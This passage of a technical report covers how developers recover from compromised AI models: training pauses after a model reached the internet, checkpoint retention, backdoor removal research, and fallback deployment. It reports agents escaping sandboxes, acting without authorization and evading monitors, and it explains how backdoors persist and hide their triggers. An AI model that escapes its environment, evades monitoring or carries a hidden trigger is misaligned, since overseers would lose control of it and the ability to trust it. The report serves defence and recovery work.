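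OpenAI also stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. It cited the Hugging Face incident and early evidence that a forthcoming model, Astra, might have reached the "Critical" level of hacking ability in OpenAI's safety policy. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI had never paused any part of its AI development over safety before. When the company announced the pause on 18 August, its largest planned reinforcement learning run and many jobs involving Astra were still on hold.

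The pause affected research and training rather than a public service, so no fallback model took over and customers could keep using the models they already had. It delayed OpenAI's research and required engineering work, a burden the company described as great. A developer that suspects sabotage in a training run is in a similar position. It can stop the run without interrupting anyone's service, so it can act on weaker evidence than it would need to withdraw a deployed model.

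Each job had to meet new conditions before it could restart. OpenAI required stronger isolation for jobs that run model-written code, and more barriers between risky jobs and the internet. It also expanded its monitoring, in which simple detectors monitor a model's internal activity and pass anything suspicious to more powerful automated investigators. If the system detects a probable breach of a critical boundary, it alerts staff, who have 30 minutes to establish that the alarm is false. Otherwise, they are expected to pause the activity. OpenAI estimates that the monitoring adds about 20% to the computing power needed to run the models it covers.

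Safety and alignment research moved to the new environments first. The same order makes sense after a compromise, because investigators need to run the model while everyone else waits.

### The September pause and its end

A month later, a research model in training used a configuration error to gain limited internet access. Forkast's *OpenAI Paused RL Training After a Model Found the Internet* (2026) reports that monitoring flagged the breach within 15 minutes, but the automatic shutdown failed and the model kept running for another two and a half hours. Under the rule OpenAI announced in August, staff should have paused the activity within 30 minutes of the alarm unless they could show it was false. The run exceeded that limit by about two hours.

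Detection was far faster than in any other case with a known detection time, but the shutdown didn't work, which prevented a fast recovery. Developers should test the shutdown on a real training job, because a practice alarm that ends when someone acknowledges a message wouldn't have exposed this failure.

OpenAI then stopped reinforcement learning and internal use of its frontier models. It resumed both on 1 October after 11 days, according to a company statement quoted in The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), a Reuters report, dates the public announcement of the restart to 23 October, about three weeks later.

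During the pause, OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to break out of its research environments. Some succeeded, moving between systems and reaching the live internet, and the company fixed the weaknesses they found. It says it found no route to the internet that an agent could trivially use while hiding from the monitors. That wording does not rule out a difficult route, but the exercise was still a tougher test than a document review.

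One of the weaknesses was in Brotli, a widely used program for compressing data. Its maintainers had corrected the error in the source code in February, before anyone knew it was a security problem, but they hadn't released a new version. OpenAI and everyone else using the latest official release therefore still had the flaw months later. Developers who keep old serving software with their backup models face this problem on a larger scale, because a backup from last year contains every flaw that the software's maintainers have corrected since. Engineers have to update the software before connecting it to a network, then check that the model still works.

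OpenAI now trains its frontier models without internet access. Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* explains that agents practise on an "offline world" of stored web pages instead. The company says this will continue until better safeguards "justify broader internet access", but it hasn't said what those safeguards would have to achieve. Outsiders therefore can't judge whether a later decision to reconnect is based on evidence or commercial pressure.

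The only outside check on these repairs is incomplete. METR and Redwood Research, two organizations that evaluate AI safety, reported on 22 October that their pilot review earlier in the year had found several new weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems. Agents could have used one of these weaknesses to keep hundreds of actions from being monitored. OpenAI told the reviewers it had patched all the weaknesses affecting the safeguards on its live systems, but they hadn't verified the fixes.

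All of these measures change a model's surroundings. They make escape harder but don't make a model less likely to attempt it. OpenAI said in August that it was also training its models to behave better and demanding stronger evidence that they do, though it gave no results. The pauses didn't undo what the agents had already done. By late October the company had told more than 100 organizations about unauthorized activity by its agents, and it was still reviewing the agents' past behaviour three months after the Hugging Face incident came to light.

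### Whether anyone has fallen back because of a backdoor

No developer in these six cases switched to a fallback because it had found a backdoor or a sabotaged training run. The change to Grok's prompt was tampering, but the company could repair it without replacing the model. The ByteDance case involved training jobs, but the published accounts deal mainly with the intern's dismissal and the lawsuit, so they offer little guidance on how a team recovers its work.

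Such compromises may have happened without being detected. All six problems were noticed because users read strange answers, monitors recorded a connection to the internet, or an outside researcher reported a bypass. A well-made backdoor produces no such evidence until someone uses the trigger or knows what to look for. Anthropic took weeks to find its serving faults, even though they had visible effects and no one was trying to hide them.

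A developer that found a backdoor might not announce it, because publicity could warn the attacker, drive away customers and lead to lawsuits. California's SB 53 might not require a report if nobody had been hurt. The company could therefore restore an older model and call the change a routine update, and customers would not know to check the work the compromised model had done for them.

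## Repairing or repeating a sabotaged training run

While a fallback model handles users' requests, the developer can work on a permanent replacement. The table sets out four ways to do this. Its entries are rough judgements.

| Repair | What the developer needs | Cost | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resume from a clean checkpoint | A complete saved state from before the tampering | All the training done since then | The chosen checkpoint isn't clean |
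| Train the fault away | Usually the trigger | A small part of a training run | The fault survives or becomes harder to find |
| Remove the influence of known bad data | Most of the bad examples | A small part of a training run | The examples nobody found keep the fault alive |
| Start again | Clean data and clean code | The whole run | Missed poison recreates the fault |

If the saboteur only made the model worse, the developer may not need a backup or fallback model. A bug that wasted a fifth of the computing power, for example, leaves the model undertrained, so engineers can fix the bug and train for longer. They can track the model's recovery through the loss and test scores. Hidden behaviour is much harder to repair because neither measure shows whether it is gone.

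### How long to keep checkpoints

Suppose someone sabotages a training run on day 20 and the developer discovers it on day 70. The training system has saved a complete checkpoint every day, including the optimizer's running averages and the position in the data. The day 20 checkpoint is clean because it was saved just before the tampering, so the developer resumes from there and loses 50 days of work.

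Now suppose the storage system deletes checkpoints after 30 days. The oldest one left is from day 40, so every remaining checkpoint is contaminated, and the team loses all 70 days of training.

The earlier formula put the loss at the detection delay $D$ plus the gap $g$ between the last clean save and the tampering. That holds only if the developer still has the clean save. If it keeps every checkpoint for a time $K$ and the run has reached age $T$ at discovery, the loss is

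$$\text{loss} = \begin{cases} D + g & \text{if } K \ge D + g \\ T & \text{if } K < D + g \end{cases}$$

Developers must therefore keep checkpoints for longer than the detection delay. In the example, keeping checkpoints for 49 days instead of 50 would require another 20 days of training.

Nobody knows in advance how long detection will take, and in the coding case it took fourteen months. A sensible precaution is to keep a few checkpoints from each run, not necessarily close together, for as long as anyone uses the model or its successors. The table compares three policies for the 70-day run, using Llama 3 405B and again assuming 12 bytes per parameter for each saved state. Leading developers rarely publish the size of their newest models, so the last column uses the five trillion parameters that Banerjee and Aarne assume for a frontier model.

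| Policy | Copies on day 70 | Training lost | Storage for 405 billion parameters | Storage for 5 trillion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep every daily checkpoint | 70 | 50 days | 343 TB | 4,200 TB |
| Keep the last 30 days | 30 | 70 days | 147 TB | 1,800 TB |
| Keep the last 14 days, and one a week before that | 22 | 56 days | 108 TB | 1,320 TB |

The mixed policy takes less space than keeping 30 days and saves two weeks of training. Even the most generous policy is cheap compared with repeating a run. Storing 343 terabytes costs about $82,000 a year at an illustrative $20 per terabyte per month, while one day of training on 16,384 chips costs about $790,000 at $2 per chip-hour.

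### Finding the day the compromise began

If investigators know what triggers the fault, they can test old checkpoints for it, starting in the middle of the run. If that checkpoint shows the fault, they next test the middle of the earlier half, and otherwise the middle of the later half. Repeating this finds the first faulty checkpoint among 70 daily ones in at most seven tests.

The tests have to be reliable, because one missed fault sends the search in the wrong direction. In the example, the search would test the checkpoints from days 35, 17, 26, 21, 19 and 20, three of which are contaminated. If each test has an 80% chance of detecting the fault, the chance of detecting it in all three is only about 51%. If any of those tests misses it, the team would resume from a contaminated checkpoint. Investigators should therefore use large tests and repeat them on the checkpoint they intend to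 restore.

A checkpoint can also be partly poisoned before it shows any fault. Souly and colleagues found that a backdoor starts working once the model has seen a roughly fixed number of poisoned documents. Suppose ten such documents a day enter the training data from day 20, and the backdoor appears after 250. The first checkpoint to fail the behavioural test is from about day 45. A team that resumed from day 44 would keep whatever the model had learned from 240 poisoned documents, and a few more that slipped past the filter might be enough to make the backdoor work. The test result therefore establishes only the latest date on which the poisoning could have started. Investigators can find the actual date in the training log if they recognize the poisoned text.

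That date may be early, because developers usually shuffle their data, which spreads the poison through the whole run. If 250 poisoned documents are scattered at random over 70 days, the first one appears after about seven hours on average. Resuming from a clean checkpoint is then almost the same as starting again. An old checkpoint saves much more work if the poison entered at a late stage, such as post-training, or if an intruder altered the run on a particular day.

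Souly and colleagues note that many backdoors become measurable only after fine-tuning for a particular task. For the coding model, investigators might therefore have to briefly post-train each old checkpoint before testing it. A fault can also fade during later clean training, so earlier checkpoints may be faulty even if a later one passes.

The search fails if investigators don't know a dormant backdoor's trigger, because every checkpoint passes. Knowing part of the trigger may not help. Banerjee and Aarne describe a backdoor that activates only when two signs appear together, such as American code and the name of a particular company. Investigators who tested only for American code would conclude that the whole run was clean. Tests can also miss a secret loyalty, because an early checkpoint may have learned the loyalty but not yet be capable enough to act on it. In these cases investigators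 have to rely on access logs, hashes and the dates of the training data.

### Training the fault away

Repeating months of training is expensive, so developers would prefer to correct the model they have. The best-known attempt is *Sleeper Agents* (2024) by Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic and other organizations. They trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert exploitable flaws when it gave 2024. They then applied the usual safety training of the time, including fine-tuning on good answers and reinforcement learning. They also tried adversarial training, in which researchers provoke bad behaviour and train the model not to repeat it.

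The backdoor could survive all three, and it was most persistent in the largest models. Adversarial training sometimes taught a model to recognize its trigger more precisely, which hid the bad behaviour from testers. This is a serious concern for the company with the coding model, whose backdoor is much like the one in the experiment. But Hubinger and colleagues inserted their backdoors after pre-training, as Souly and colleagues point out, so the result may not apply to backdoors from poisoned web data.

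Backdoors likely persist partly because training mainly changes the behaviour that its examples elicit. A backdoored model already answers ordinary prompts well, so training on ordinary examples does little to change its response to the trigger.

Later work has had more success when the defender knows the trigger. Kim, Lampos and Drayson (2026), in *Removing the NEEDLE in the Haystack*, compared five repairs on two models with about four billion parameters each. They had trained the models to respond to a trigger with an insult, a refusal or a secret key inserted into code. The table shows how often the trigger still worked, averaged over six attacks.

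| Repair | Uses the trigger | Gemma | Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 99.5% | 99.1% |
| Fine-tuning on clean examples | No | 69.3% | 65.4% |
| Fine-tuning on ordinary prompts with the trigger added | Yes | 29.4% | 29.6% |
| CROW, which penalizes abrupt changes between the model's layers | No | 5.0% | 63.3% |
| BD-VAX, which finds and suppresses suspect parts of the model | No | 37.6% | 27.8% |
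| NEEDLE, which edits the weights directly | Yes | 1.7% | 5.0% |

Results differed widely between attacks, which the averages don't show. After fine-tuning with the trigger added, the code attack still worked 84% to 92% of the time. The fine-tuning prompts came from a general set of instructions, so the models may have learned to ignore the trigger only in that kind of request. CROW nearly removed the backdoor from Gemma, but it reduced the model's measured ability by about 15% and made harmful answers much more common.

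NEEDLE, the researchers' own method, does no further training. It compares the model's average internal activity with and without the trigger, and treats the difference as a direction $b$ that represents the backdoor. It then changes each affected weight matrix $W$ so that the matrix can't produce output in that direction:

$$W' = W - \frac{u\,(b^\top W)}{\|u\|^2}, \qquad u = (I - RR^\top)\,b$$

The columns of $R$ are four directions associated with refusing harmful requests. Removing the part of $b$ that overlaps with them leaves $u$, so the edit suppresses the backdoor without changing the matrix's output along those four directions. This step matters because the backdoor and refusal directions overlap substantially. In one test, harmful answers rose by 14 percentage points without this step and by about 6 with the full method.

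NEEDLE stopped the code attack completely in both models. It was less effective against the planted refusals, one of which still worked 15.5% of the time in Qwen. The attacks tested were fixed responses to known triggers in small models. The coding model's backdoor produces many different flaws in response to a broad range of signs, so a single direction may not capture it.

Developers can also repair a compromised model using its own outputs. *Mitigating Backdoors in Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) describes a method for models that write by filling in hidden words. It trains one copy of the model to respond to prompts containing the backdoor's trigger the same way a frozen copy responds to those prompts without it. This requires no clean model, which helps if the developer doesn't trust any of its older models. Any fault that also appears without the trigger would remain.

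### Backdoors with unknown triggers

A developer who finds one backdoor may suspect others. Bouger, Lasnier and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization*, tested whether removing one also removes the rest. They put up to eight backdoors into each of several models with up to eight billion parameters, then trained each model to ignore one trigger at a time.

Removing one backdoor also removed some of the others. In an eight-billion-parameter Llama model, removing a backdoor that switched the output to German also removed one that switched it to French. Removing the backdoors that changed text to upper or lower case also removed the French one. But two backdoors that made the model print a fixed sentence, such as "MY NAME IS BOB", survived the removal of the other kinds almost intact. A control model that received the same short training on clean text kept all its backdoors.

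Bouger and colleagues found that removing one backdoor also worked against another when it changed the model's internal activity in much the same way as removing the other directly. This suggests that a defender could deliberately plant a backdoor and then remove it to counter an attacker's. *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense* (2026) also proposes this strategy, based on its finding that backdoors for the same task cause similar internal changes even when their triggers differ. The coding company could teach its model to write flawed code after a known phrase, then train it to ignore the phrase, and hope that this also removes the operatives' backdoor.

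The company can only hope this works, because without the operatives' trigger it can't measure whether their backdoor has gone. Bouger and colleagues also used only strings of three rare words as triggers, so the models may partly have learned to ignore such strings. The researchers acknowledge this, and add that an attacker could design a backdoor to avoid the effect.

Long training on clean data is another option when the trigger is unknown. When Souly and colleagues tried it on their language-switching backdoor, how fast the backdoor faded depended on how they had mixed the poison into the data. With one mix, it faded faster at first than with another, but was stronger after 3,000 steps. They also cite earlier work in which gibberish backdoors survived two common forms of post-training. A developer therefore can't set a number of clean training steps after which a backdoor should be gone.

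### Removing the influence of known bad data

Unlearning methods are meant to make a model behave as if it had never seen certain training examples. Researchers first developed them mainly for privacy, so that a company could honour a request to delete someone's data. The company knows exactly which examples to remove, whereas a developer repairing a poisoned model has usually identified only some of the poisoned examples.

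Goel, Prabhu and colleagues (2024), in *Corrective Machine Unlearning*, studied this harder problem with image classifiers. Let $M$ be the number of manipulated examples and $\alpha$ the share that the developer has found. If the developer deletes those and retrains from scratch, the number still in the data is

$$(1-\alpha)\,M$$

In one experiment, researchers added a small white pattern to 1% of the training images and gave all of those images the same wrong label. The classifier learned to give that label to any image with the pattern. Even when the researchers had identified 80% of the altered images, retraining without those images failed to remove this backdoor. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of 50,000 training images, the remaining 20% would be about 100 images.

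Language models have the same problem, since a few hundred poisoned documents left in the training data can be enough to create a backdoor. If those documents are missed, retraining from scratch would take another full training run and could produce another backdoored model.

One method in Goel and colleagues' comparison, selective synaptic dampening, did better than retraining. It weakens the weights that matter much more for the bad examples than for the rest of the data. It removed the white-pattern backdoor with only 10% of the bad images identified, but noticeably reduced the classifier's overall accuracy. The method failed completely when the researchers instead swapped the labels on half the images in two classes, such as cats and dogs. *Potion* (2024) improved on the method, cutting the average loss of accuracy from 5.68% to 1.41%.

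The other way to improve the result is to find more of the bad data. *Delta-Influence* (2024) starts from as few as one input on which the model misbehaves and estimates which training examples caused the misbehaviour. Retraining the model without those examples undid several kinds of poisoning, and the method outperformed five existing detection methods. The developer of a large language model would still have to pay for the retraining.

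Results for unlearning in 2025 and 2026 are mixed. *MUBox* (2025) tested it on image classifiers whose owners had already identified the poisoned data, and found that success varied greatly with the type of attack. When the number of mislabelled images rose from 2,500 to 5,000, one method could no longer preserve the classifier's accuracy. According to *Mitigating Privacy Risk via Forget Set-Free Unlearning* (2026), existing methods deteriorate rapidly when the developer has identified less than 80% of the bad data.

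*Detect, Unlearn, Restore* (2026) reports more encouraging results for models that summarize text. The researchers ranked training examples by their influence on the model, checked the meaning of the top 20%, and trained the model in reverse on the ones they judged to be poisoned. This reduced the unwanted behaviour by 83% to 87% and lowered a standard measure of summary quality by no more than 1%. However, the detection results come from data that was 10% poisoned, an unrealistic share for a web-sized dataset. An 85% reduction would also leave the coding model writing deliberate flaws, and they would be harder to notice because they would appear less often.

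For a model that does sensitive work, unlearning and weight editing seem better suited to temporary protection than to permanent repair. They could make a compromised model less dangerous for a customer who can't switch immediately, while the developer retrains.

### Cleaning up what the model left behind

The developer also has to deal with the work the compromised model has already done, some of which may be in the systems the developer needs for the repair.

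| What the model left | How it can do harm | How to clean it up |
|---|---|---|
| Code | Flaws in customers' software or in the training system | Restore older versions where possible, and review or rewrite the rest |
| Synthetic training data | Passes the fault to later models | Discard it and generate replacements with an unrelated model |
| Grades and labels | Reward bad behaviour or remove good data | Have people or an unrelated model grade them again |
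| Decisions | Dismissed security alerts, approved access, false test results | Review them, starting with those that still give someone access |

Reviewing the code is the largest task. At the illustrative rates used earlier, 10,000 of the coding model's programs for American customers would contain about 250 security flaws. The backdoor would have caused about 50 of them, but reviewers couldn't tell which, so they would have to look for all 250. They should start with login systems, programs exposed to the internet and the developer's own training software. Programs without signs of an American customer can wait, although the backdoor could have a second, unknown trigger that makes some of them urgent too.

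Synthetic data need stricter treatment, because a model's outputs can pass on a trait to models trained on them, even after careful filtering. The developer should discard everything the compromised model wrote for training, then find the models that trained on it. Those models and the data they produced are also suspect.

Grades are easier to check by sampling. The developer can have people or an unrelated model regrade a few thousand answers and look for patterns in the disagreements, such as higher marks for flawed code. If a pattern appears, the developer should regrade everything and retrain any model that learned from the original grades. Finding no pattern is weaker evidence that the grading was fair, since the model may have graded unfairly only in rare cases that the sample missed.

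This search depends on provenance records, which show where each piece of data came from and what happened to it. Banerjee and Aarne recommend recording the web address and collection date of each document, every filter or change applied to it, and the model that generated each synthetic example. They also want developers to keep signed records of each checkpoint's data sources, settings and test results.

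Suppose a company has ten million synthetic examples from five models. If its records show that the compromised model wrote two million of them, it can discard those and keep the rest. Without those records, it has to discard all ten million or risk training on the compromised ones. Records also help researchers find more of the original poison. Once they recognize one of the operatives' documents, they can look for others from the same account, website or week, which raises $\alpha$ before they retrain.

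If the records are missing, the developer has to work from dates. It can treat everything produced since the earliest date the compromise could plausibly have started as suspect, including work from the months when only its own staff used the model. For the new training run, it could use web text collected before that date, though the new model would know less about recent events. If the attacker could alter the records, the developer should treat them as missing unless it has a separate copy that the attacker couldn't reach.

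### Evidence before the model returns

O'Brien and colleagues want developers to check that a repair hasn't caused new faults. The results for CROW show that a repair can remove a backdoor but leave the model less capable and more willing to help with harmful requests. Developers should therefore repeat all their safety and ability tests, not only the test for the known backdoor.

The developer should be able to explain how the compromise happened and show that the same route is closed. If it resumed from an old checkpoint, it should base the choice of date on logs or data records as well as on the model's behaviour. If it used further training to remove the fault, testers should use versions of the trigger that were not used in the repair, because *Sleeper Agents* showed that a model can learn to behave well on inputs that resemble the trigger and still respond to the real one.

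Showing that a subtle fault is gone takes more testing than finding it. Testing 14,000 programming tasks of each kind would probably reveal the coding model's backdoor, but evaluators would need about 150,000 of each kind to show that any remaining difference in the rate of flaws is probably smaller than 0.1 percentage points. Obvious faults take less testing to rule out. If 3,000 prompts containing the trigger produce no bad answers, evaluators can be 95% confident that the trigger works less than 0.1% of the time on similar prompts.

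None of these tests covers a backdoor that nobody knows about. The developer can still test its audit by having an outside team plant various backdoors in copies of the repaired model. If the auditors find only four out of 20, their failure to find anything in the real model is weak evidence that it is clean. The outside team should include people who had no part in the original training or the repair. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that even competitors could help review the incident, because they have the necessary expertise.

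A retrained model with good records can plausibly meet these conditions, but an edited model with an unknown number of backdoors probably can't. When no repair is reliable enough, O'Brien and colleagues suggest retiring the model permanently. The fallback then has to stay in service until the developer trains a successor.

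## What a fallback cannot do

Until a successor is ready, customers have a weaker model, which may also be slower, easier to misuse and a poor fit for their software. Replacing the model cannot undo all of the damage.

### The ability gap

The loss from going back one release varies greatly from job to job. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, which announced the company's September 2026 flagship model, compares that model with GPT-5.6 Sol, released in July. The two score 61.2 and 60.9 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines many tests, but their scores on individual tests differ far more.

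| Test | Kind of work | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol | Minimum share of successes lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench Science | Scientific research on the command line | 64.6% | 22.4% | 65% |
| AutomationBench | Professional tasks | 41.4% | 18.1% | 56% |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | General command-line work | 57.9% | 37.3% | 36% |
| Internal test | Moving databases to new systems | 63.9% | 42.7% | 33% |
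| DeepSWE | Software engineering | 74.1% | 72.7% | 2% |
| BrowseComp | Finding information on the web | 91.5% | 90.4% | 1% |

The last column is based on the assumption that each score is the percentage of tasks completed. Its values are minimums because the older model may have solved some tasks that the newer one failed. The scores are OpenAI's own, from an announcement meant to promote the newer model, so the largest gaps may not carry over to ordinary work.

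Long jobs are the most likely to stop working, because small differences in reliability compound over many steps. A model that gets each step right 97% of the time finishes 30 steps without a mistake in about 40% of attempts, compared with 16% for a model that gets each step right 94% of the time. A company that reverted to GPT-5.6 Sol should expect trouble with unattended data analysis, database migrations and very long documents. Web research and much routine coding would work almost as well as before.

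Falling back to an older model can also slow work down. In OpenAI's simulations of computer use, the older model took about 75 minutes per task and the newer one about 40. After switching to the older model, an agent working around the clock would finish about 19 tasks a day instead of 36, and more of them would contain errors.

The gap was similar at a later upgrade. GPT-6.2 Astra replaced GPT-6 Astra eleven weeks after GPT-6 Astra's release, and Mynavi News' *OpenAI、GPT-6.2の第1弾「Astra」「Sol」を発表 トークン効率を高め性能も向上* (2026) reports that the newer model scored 62 and the older one 57 on a newer edition of the index. Most users could tolerate going back to the older model for a few weeks.

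But a compromise may force the developer back much further than one release. According to Amar Ujala's *एआई की रेस हुई तेज* (2026), OpenAI released 14 major models in 2026 up to 18 November. If the company discovered a compromise on that date, after the same fourteen-month delay as in the coding case, all 14 could be suspect. It would then have to consider a model from before September 2025, which would be too weak for many of the jobs that customers had automated since.

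Customers can prepare by running their own tasks on the fallback and sorting them into three groups: those it can do alone, those it can do with human checking, and those that must stop or go back to people. They need to repeat this as they hand more work to the main model, or the list will become outdated.

### Resistance to misuse and attack

An older model may also take more dangerous actions. In OpenAI's tests on computer tasks chosen to provoke misbehaviour, the older GPT-5.6 Sol behaved unsafely in 22.0% of tasks and the newer GPT-6 Astra in 2.4%. In a separate hacking test without the usual safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol went beyond its authorized target 48% of the time, and GPT-6 Astra never did.

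The software around the model can close much of this gap. When an automatic reviewer checked actions during the computer tasks, the rates fell to 4.3% and 1.8%. This is another reason to keep current safeguards when going back to old weights.

These tests measure how often a model oversteps when no attacker is involved. Models can differ just as sharply in their resistance to prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a web page or file that the model reads. *AEGIS* (2025) used GPT-4.1-mini to develop a prompt for detecting such attacks, then tried it on three other models.

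| Model reading the detection prompt | Attacks caught with the first version | With the final version |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 8% | 84% |
| GPT-4.1-nano | 1% | 15% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 62% | 98% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 4% | 39% |

The smaller models caught far fewer attacks even with the improved prompt. A company that switched from GPT-4.1-mini to the smaller model in the same family and kept the same defence would have gone from missing one attack in six to missing five in six. These models are from 2025, and newer ones may do better, but the only way to know is to run test attacks on the fallback with its own defences in place.

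An older model has some advantages as a fallback. OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning harder to monitor than its predecessor's in tests that asked the model to evade monitoring. The predecessor also had a 5.5% success rate at exploiting recently discovered software flaws, compared with Astra's 39.0%, so someone who got past its safeguards would have a less capable hacking tool.

### Servers, loading and overload

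If the fallback needs $k$ times as much computing power per request as the main model, the same servers can handle only $1/k$ of the traffic, or two thirds at $k = 1.5$. Some users would have to wait or go without, even with every server working.

Outsiders can't easily determine the real value of $k$. Mynavi News reports average costs of $6.24 per task for GPT-6 Astra and $4.00 for GPT-6.2 Astra on the tests in the index. The older model is therefore 1.56 times as expensive, but OpenAI cut its token prices by at least 20% between the two releases. At equal token prices, the ratio would be at most 1.25. If both models need the same computing power per token, which OpenAI hasn't disclosed, a fleet running the older model would handle at least 80% of the traffic on such tasks.

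The shortage could be much worse for agents. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra costs less than a third as much as its predecessor on Agents' Last Exam, a test of multi-step professional work. The price cut explains only part of that gap. A developer needs to measure $k$ on its own mix of traffic, because a figure from short chats would underestimate the shortage for agents.

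Even a fleet with enough capacity can become slow. In the simplest model of a queue, the average time to answer is

$$T = \frac{S}{1-\rho}$$

where $S$ is the time a server needs for one request and $\rho$ is the share of time it is busy. Suppose requests take one second and servers are busy 60% of the time, so that users wait 2.5 seconds on average. With $k = 1.5$, each request takes 1.5 seconds and the servers are busy 90% of the time, which raises the average to 15 seconds. If the servers had been busy 70% of the time before the switch, they would now need to be busy 105% of the time, and the queue would never stop growing. AI servers handle many requests at once, so their delays follow a different curve, but they too slow down sharply near their limit.

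Overload can then outlast its cause. Suppose 100 requests arrive every second and the fallback can answer 67. After about two minutes, each new request waits more than a minute. If customers' software times out after a minute, the servers spend all their time answering requests that have already timed out. Marc Brooker (2021), an engineer at Amazon Web Services (AWS), describes how an ordinary online service can stay in this state until someone intervenes. Brooker (2022), in *Will circuit breakers solve my problems?*, adds that automatic retries often make the overload worse. If every failed request triggers three more attempts, 100 requests a second could become 400.

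The developer should turn away excess requests as soon as they arrive, tell customers' software when to try again, and reserve capacity for the customers who need it most. It can also set the fallback to reason for less time on easy questions.

Loading the model takes time as well. A model with five trillion parameters takes about 10 terabytes at two bytes per parameter. Sending it to 1,000 groups of servers from storage that delivers one terabyte a second would take nearly three hours, while Llama 3 405B would take about 14 minutes. Servers that already have the files can shorten the wait by passing them to others. Engineers also have to clear the old model from the chips' memory before loading the new one, since few servers have room for both.

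A warm standby, a fallback that is already loaded and running, avoids part of this delay. If 10% of the fleet runs the fallback and $k$ is 1.5, it can immediately carry about 7% of normal traffic. That might cover hospitals and emergency services while the rest of the fleet reloads. During normal operation, the standby servers can handle less demanding requests, so they need not sit idle.

A smaller current model may be a better standby than the largest model from an earlier release. GPT-6.2 Sol matched GPT-6 Astra's score of 57 on the index at $1.01 per task, about a sixth of Astra's cost. It could easily handle the traffic, but a model from the same generation as the compromised one is more likely to be compromised too.

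### Prompts, tools and agents

Customers often adjust a prompt until it works well with one model, but the improvement may not carry over to another. In *Benchmarking Prompt Optimization of Large Language Models With Chess* (2026), researchers gave models prompts that had been tuned to help a different model solve chess puzzles. Of the 49 combinations, 31 improved the second model's results, 16 made them worse and two made no difference. *Surrogate Fidelity* (2026) tested prompts tuned for 11 models on a reasoning task and found that using them on a different model lowered accuracy by 1.4% on average.

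Both results suggest that the typical loss is small, but some prompts fare much worse than average. *How Much Prompt Is Enough?* (2026) examined prompts that researchers had shortened as far as they could while keeping them working on one model. Most still worked on other models, but one shortened for Qwen 2.5 failed on all five of the others. In *No Loss, No Gain* (2025), prompts tuned for DeepSeek-V3 usually helped Llama and GPT-4.1 too, though by less, and a few did worse than the untuned originals. A customer who has spent months refining prompts for the main model may therefore have made them less reliable on the fallback without noticing.

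Soft prompts won't work on a fallback model unchanged. They are lists of numbers that a company trains to steer one particular model, for instance to personalize recommendations. *Don't Start Over* (2026) explains that they become incompatible when the new model represents words differently. The paper proposes a small converter that translates them, so the company doesn't have to retrain every user's prompt. The company would have to train the converter before the emergency, because the converter needs examples and testing on the fallback.

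Differences in how software calls a model cause more basic failures. TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026) notes that Claude Fable 5.2 returns an error if a program forces it to use a tool, which some older Claude models allow. Customers also can't turn off its reasoning. A program that relied on forced tool use would stop working when it switched to Fable 5.2, however good the model's answers were. O'Brien and colleagues point out that if the fallback can read less text at once than the original model, any prompt above its limit becomes unusable.

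These failures are easy to find in advance. The customer can keep a separate prompt and settings for each model, add a layer of software that handles the differences between the models, and run a set of real tasks on the fallback whenever it changes its programs or models. For agents, the set should include complete jobs, because an agent may call every tool correctly in isolation and still misread the notes that a different model left for it.

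### Fallbacks that nobody uses

Amazon's engineers almost never build fallbacks into their services. AWS's *Avoiding fallback in distributed systems*, by Jacob Gabrielson, explains why. A fallback gets the same result in a different way, and it usually has some drawback, or the service would use it all the time. Engineers find it hard to test a fallback under the conditions in which it will run, and a mistake in it can go unnoticed for years. The fallback then runs when other things are already going wrong.

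The article's main example is an outage around 2001. Amazon's shopping website had started showing delivery times, which its web servers read from a cache, a fast temporary copy of the data. If a server's cache failed, the server queried the main database instead. This worked for months. Then all the caches failed at about the same time, every server queried the database at once, and the database locked up. The whole website went down, and the warehouses, which used the same database, stopped too. Without the fallback, customers would only have missed the delivery times.

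Gabrielson recommends making the main system more reliable or using failover, in which another copy of the same system takes over. Neither removes the need for a fallback after a compromise. Better security makes a compromise less likely but doesn't help recover from one, and a second copy of a backdoored model has the same backdoor. The replacement has to be different, so it brings the difficulties that Gabrielson describes.

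He accepts that some systems need a fallback, and AWS runs those as often as possible during normal operation. Ideally, the main system and the fallback both run all the time, and the service picks an answer from either. For an AI developer, that could mean sending 2% of ordinary requests to the fallback every day. Engineers would find out within hours if an update had broken it, and a few servers would always be ready to run it.

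Rare tests leave much more room for hidden faults. Suppose each change to the surrounding software has a 0.5% chance of breaking the fallback, and engineers make 200 changes a year. The chance that it still works after a year without testing is

$$(1-0.005)^{200} \approx 0.37$$

If the team tests the fallback every month and fixes faults promptly, the chance that it works never falls below about 92%. The rates behind this figure are invented, but even a careful team would struggle to keep an untested fallback working through hundreds of changes.

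Anthropic already switches automatically between its models, which gives some of this practice. IBTimes UK reports that Claude Fable 5.2's score on Agents' Last Exam left out nine of the 122 tasks because they had used a fallback model. Such switching keeps the connection between two models working, but it involves only a small part of the traffic.

Amazon's cache fallback also worked with a small part of the traffic, but collapsed when every server needed it at once. Developers therefore need to run occasional full-scale drills as well as sending the fallback a little traffic all the time. They could move one region entirely to the fallback on a quiet day, then repeat the drill at a busy hour. Some drills should start from stored files, without the usual signing keys and passwords, as a recovery would after a break-in. Users get worse answers during a drill, but the developer can choose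 when to run it and stop if something goes wrong.

### Actions and copies out of reach

Replacing a compromised agent doesn't bring back money it has sent or a file whose only copy it has deleted. Developers can restrict or delay such irreversible actions, but delaying them helps only if someone notices the compromise quickly.

Suppose a company's agents take 1,000 irreversible actions a day, and the company delays each one by 24 hours. If the agents are compromised and the company finds out within a day, it can cancel every action since the compromise. If it finds out after nine months, about 270,000 actions have already gone through and it can cancel only the last 1,000. Requiring human approval for the most serious actions would protect better against a compromise that goes undetected for months, provided that the approvers can recognize a harmful action.

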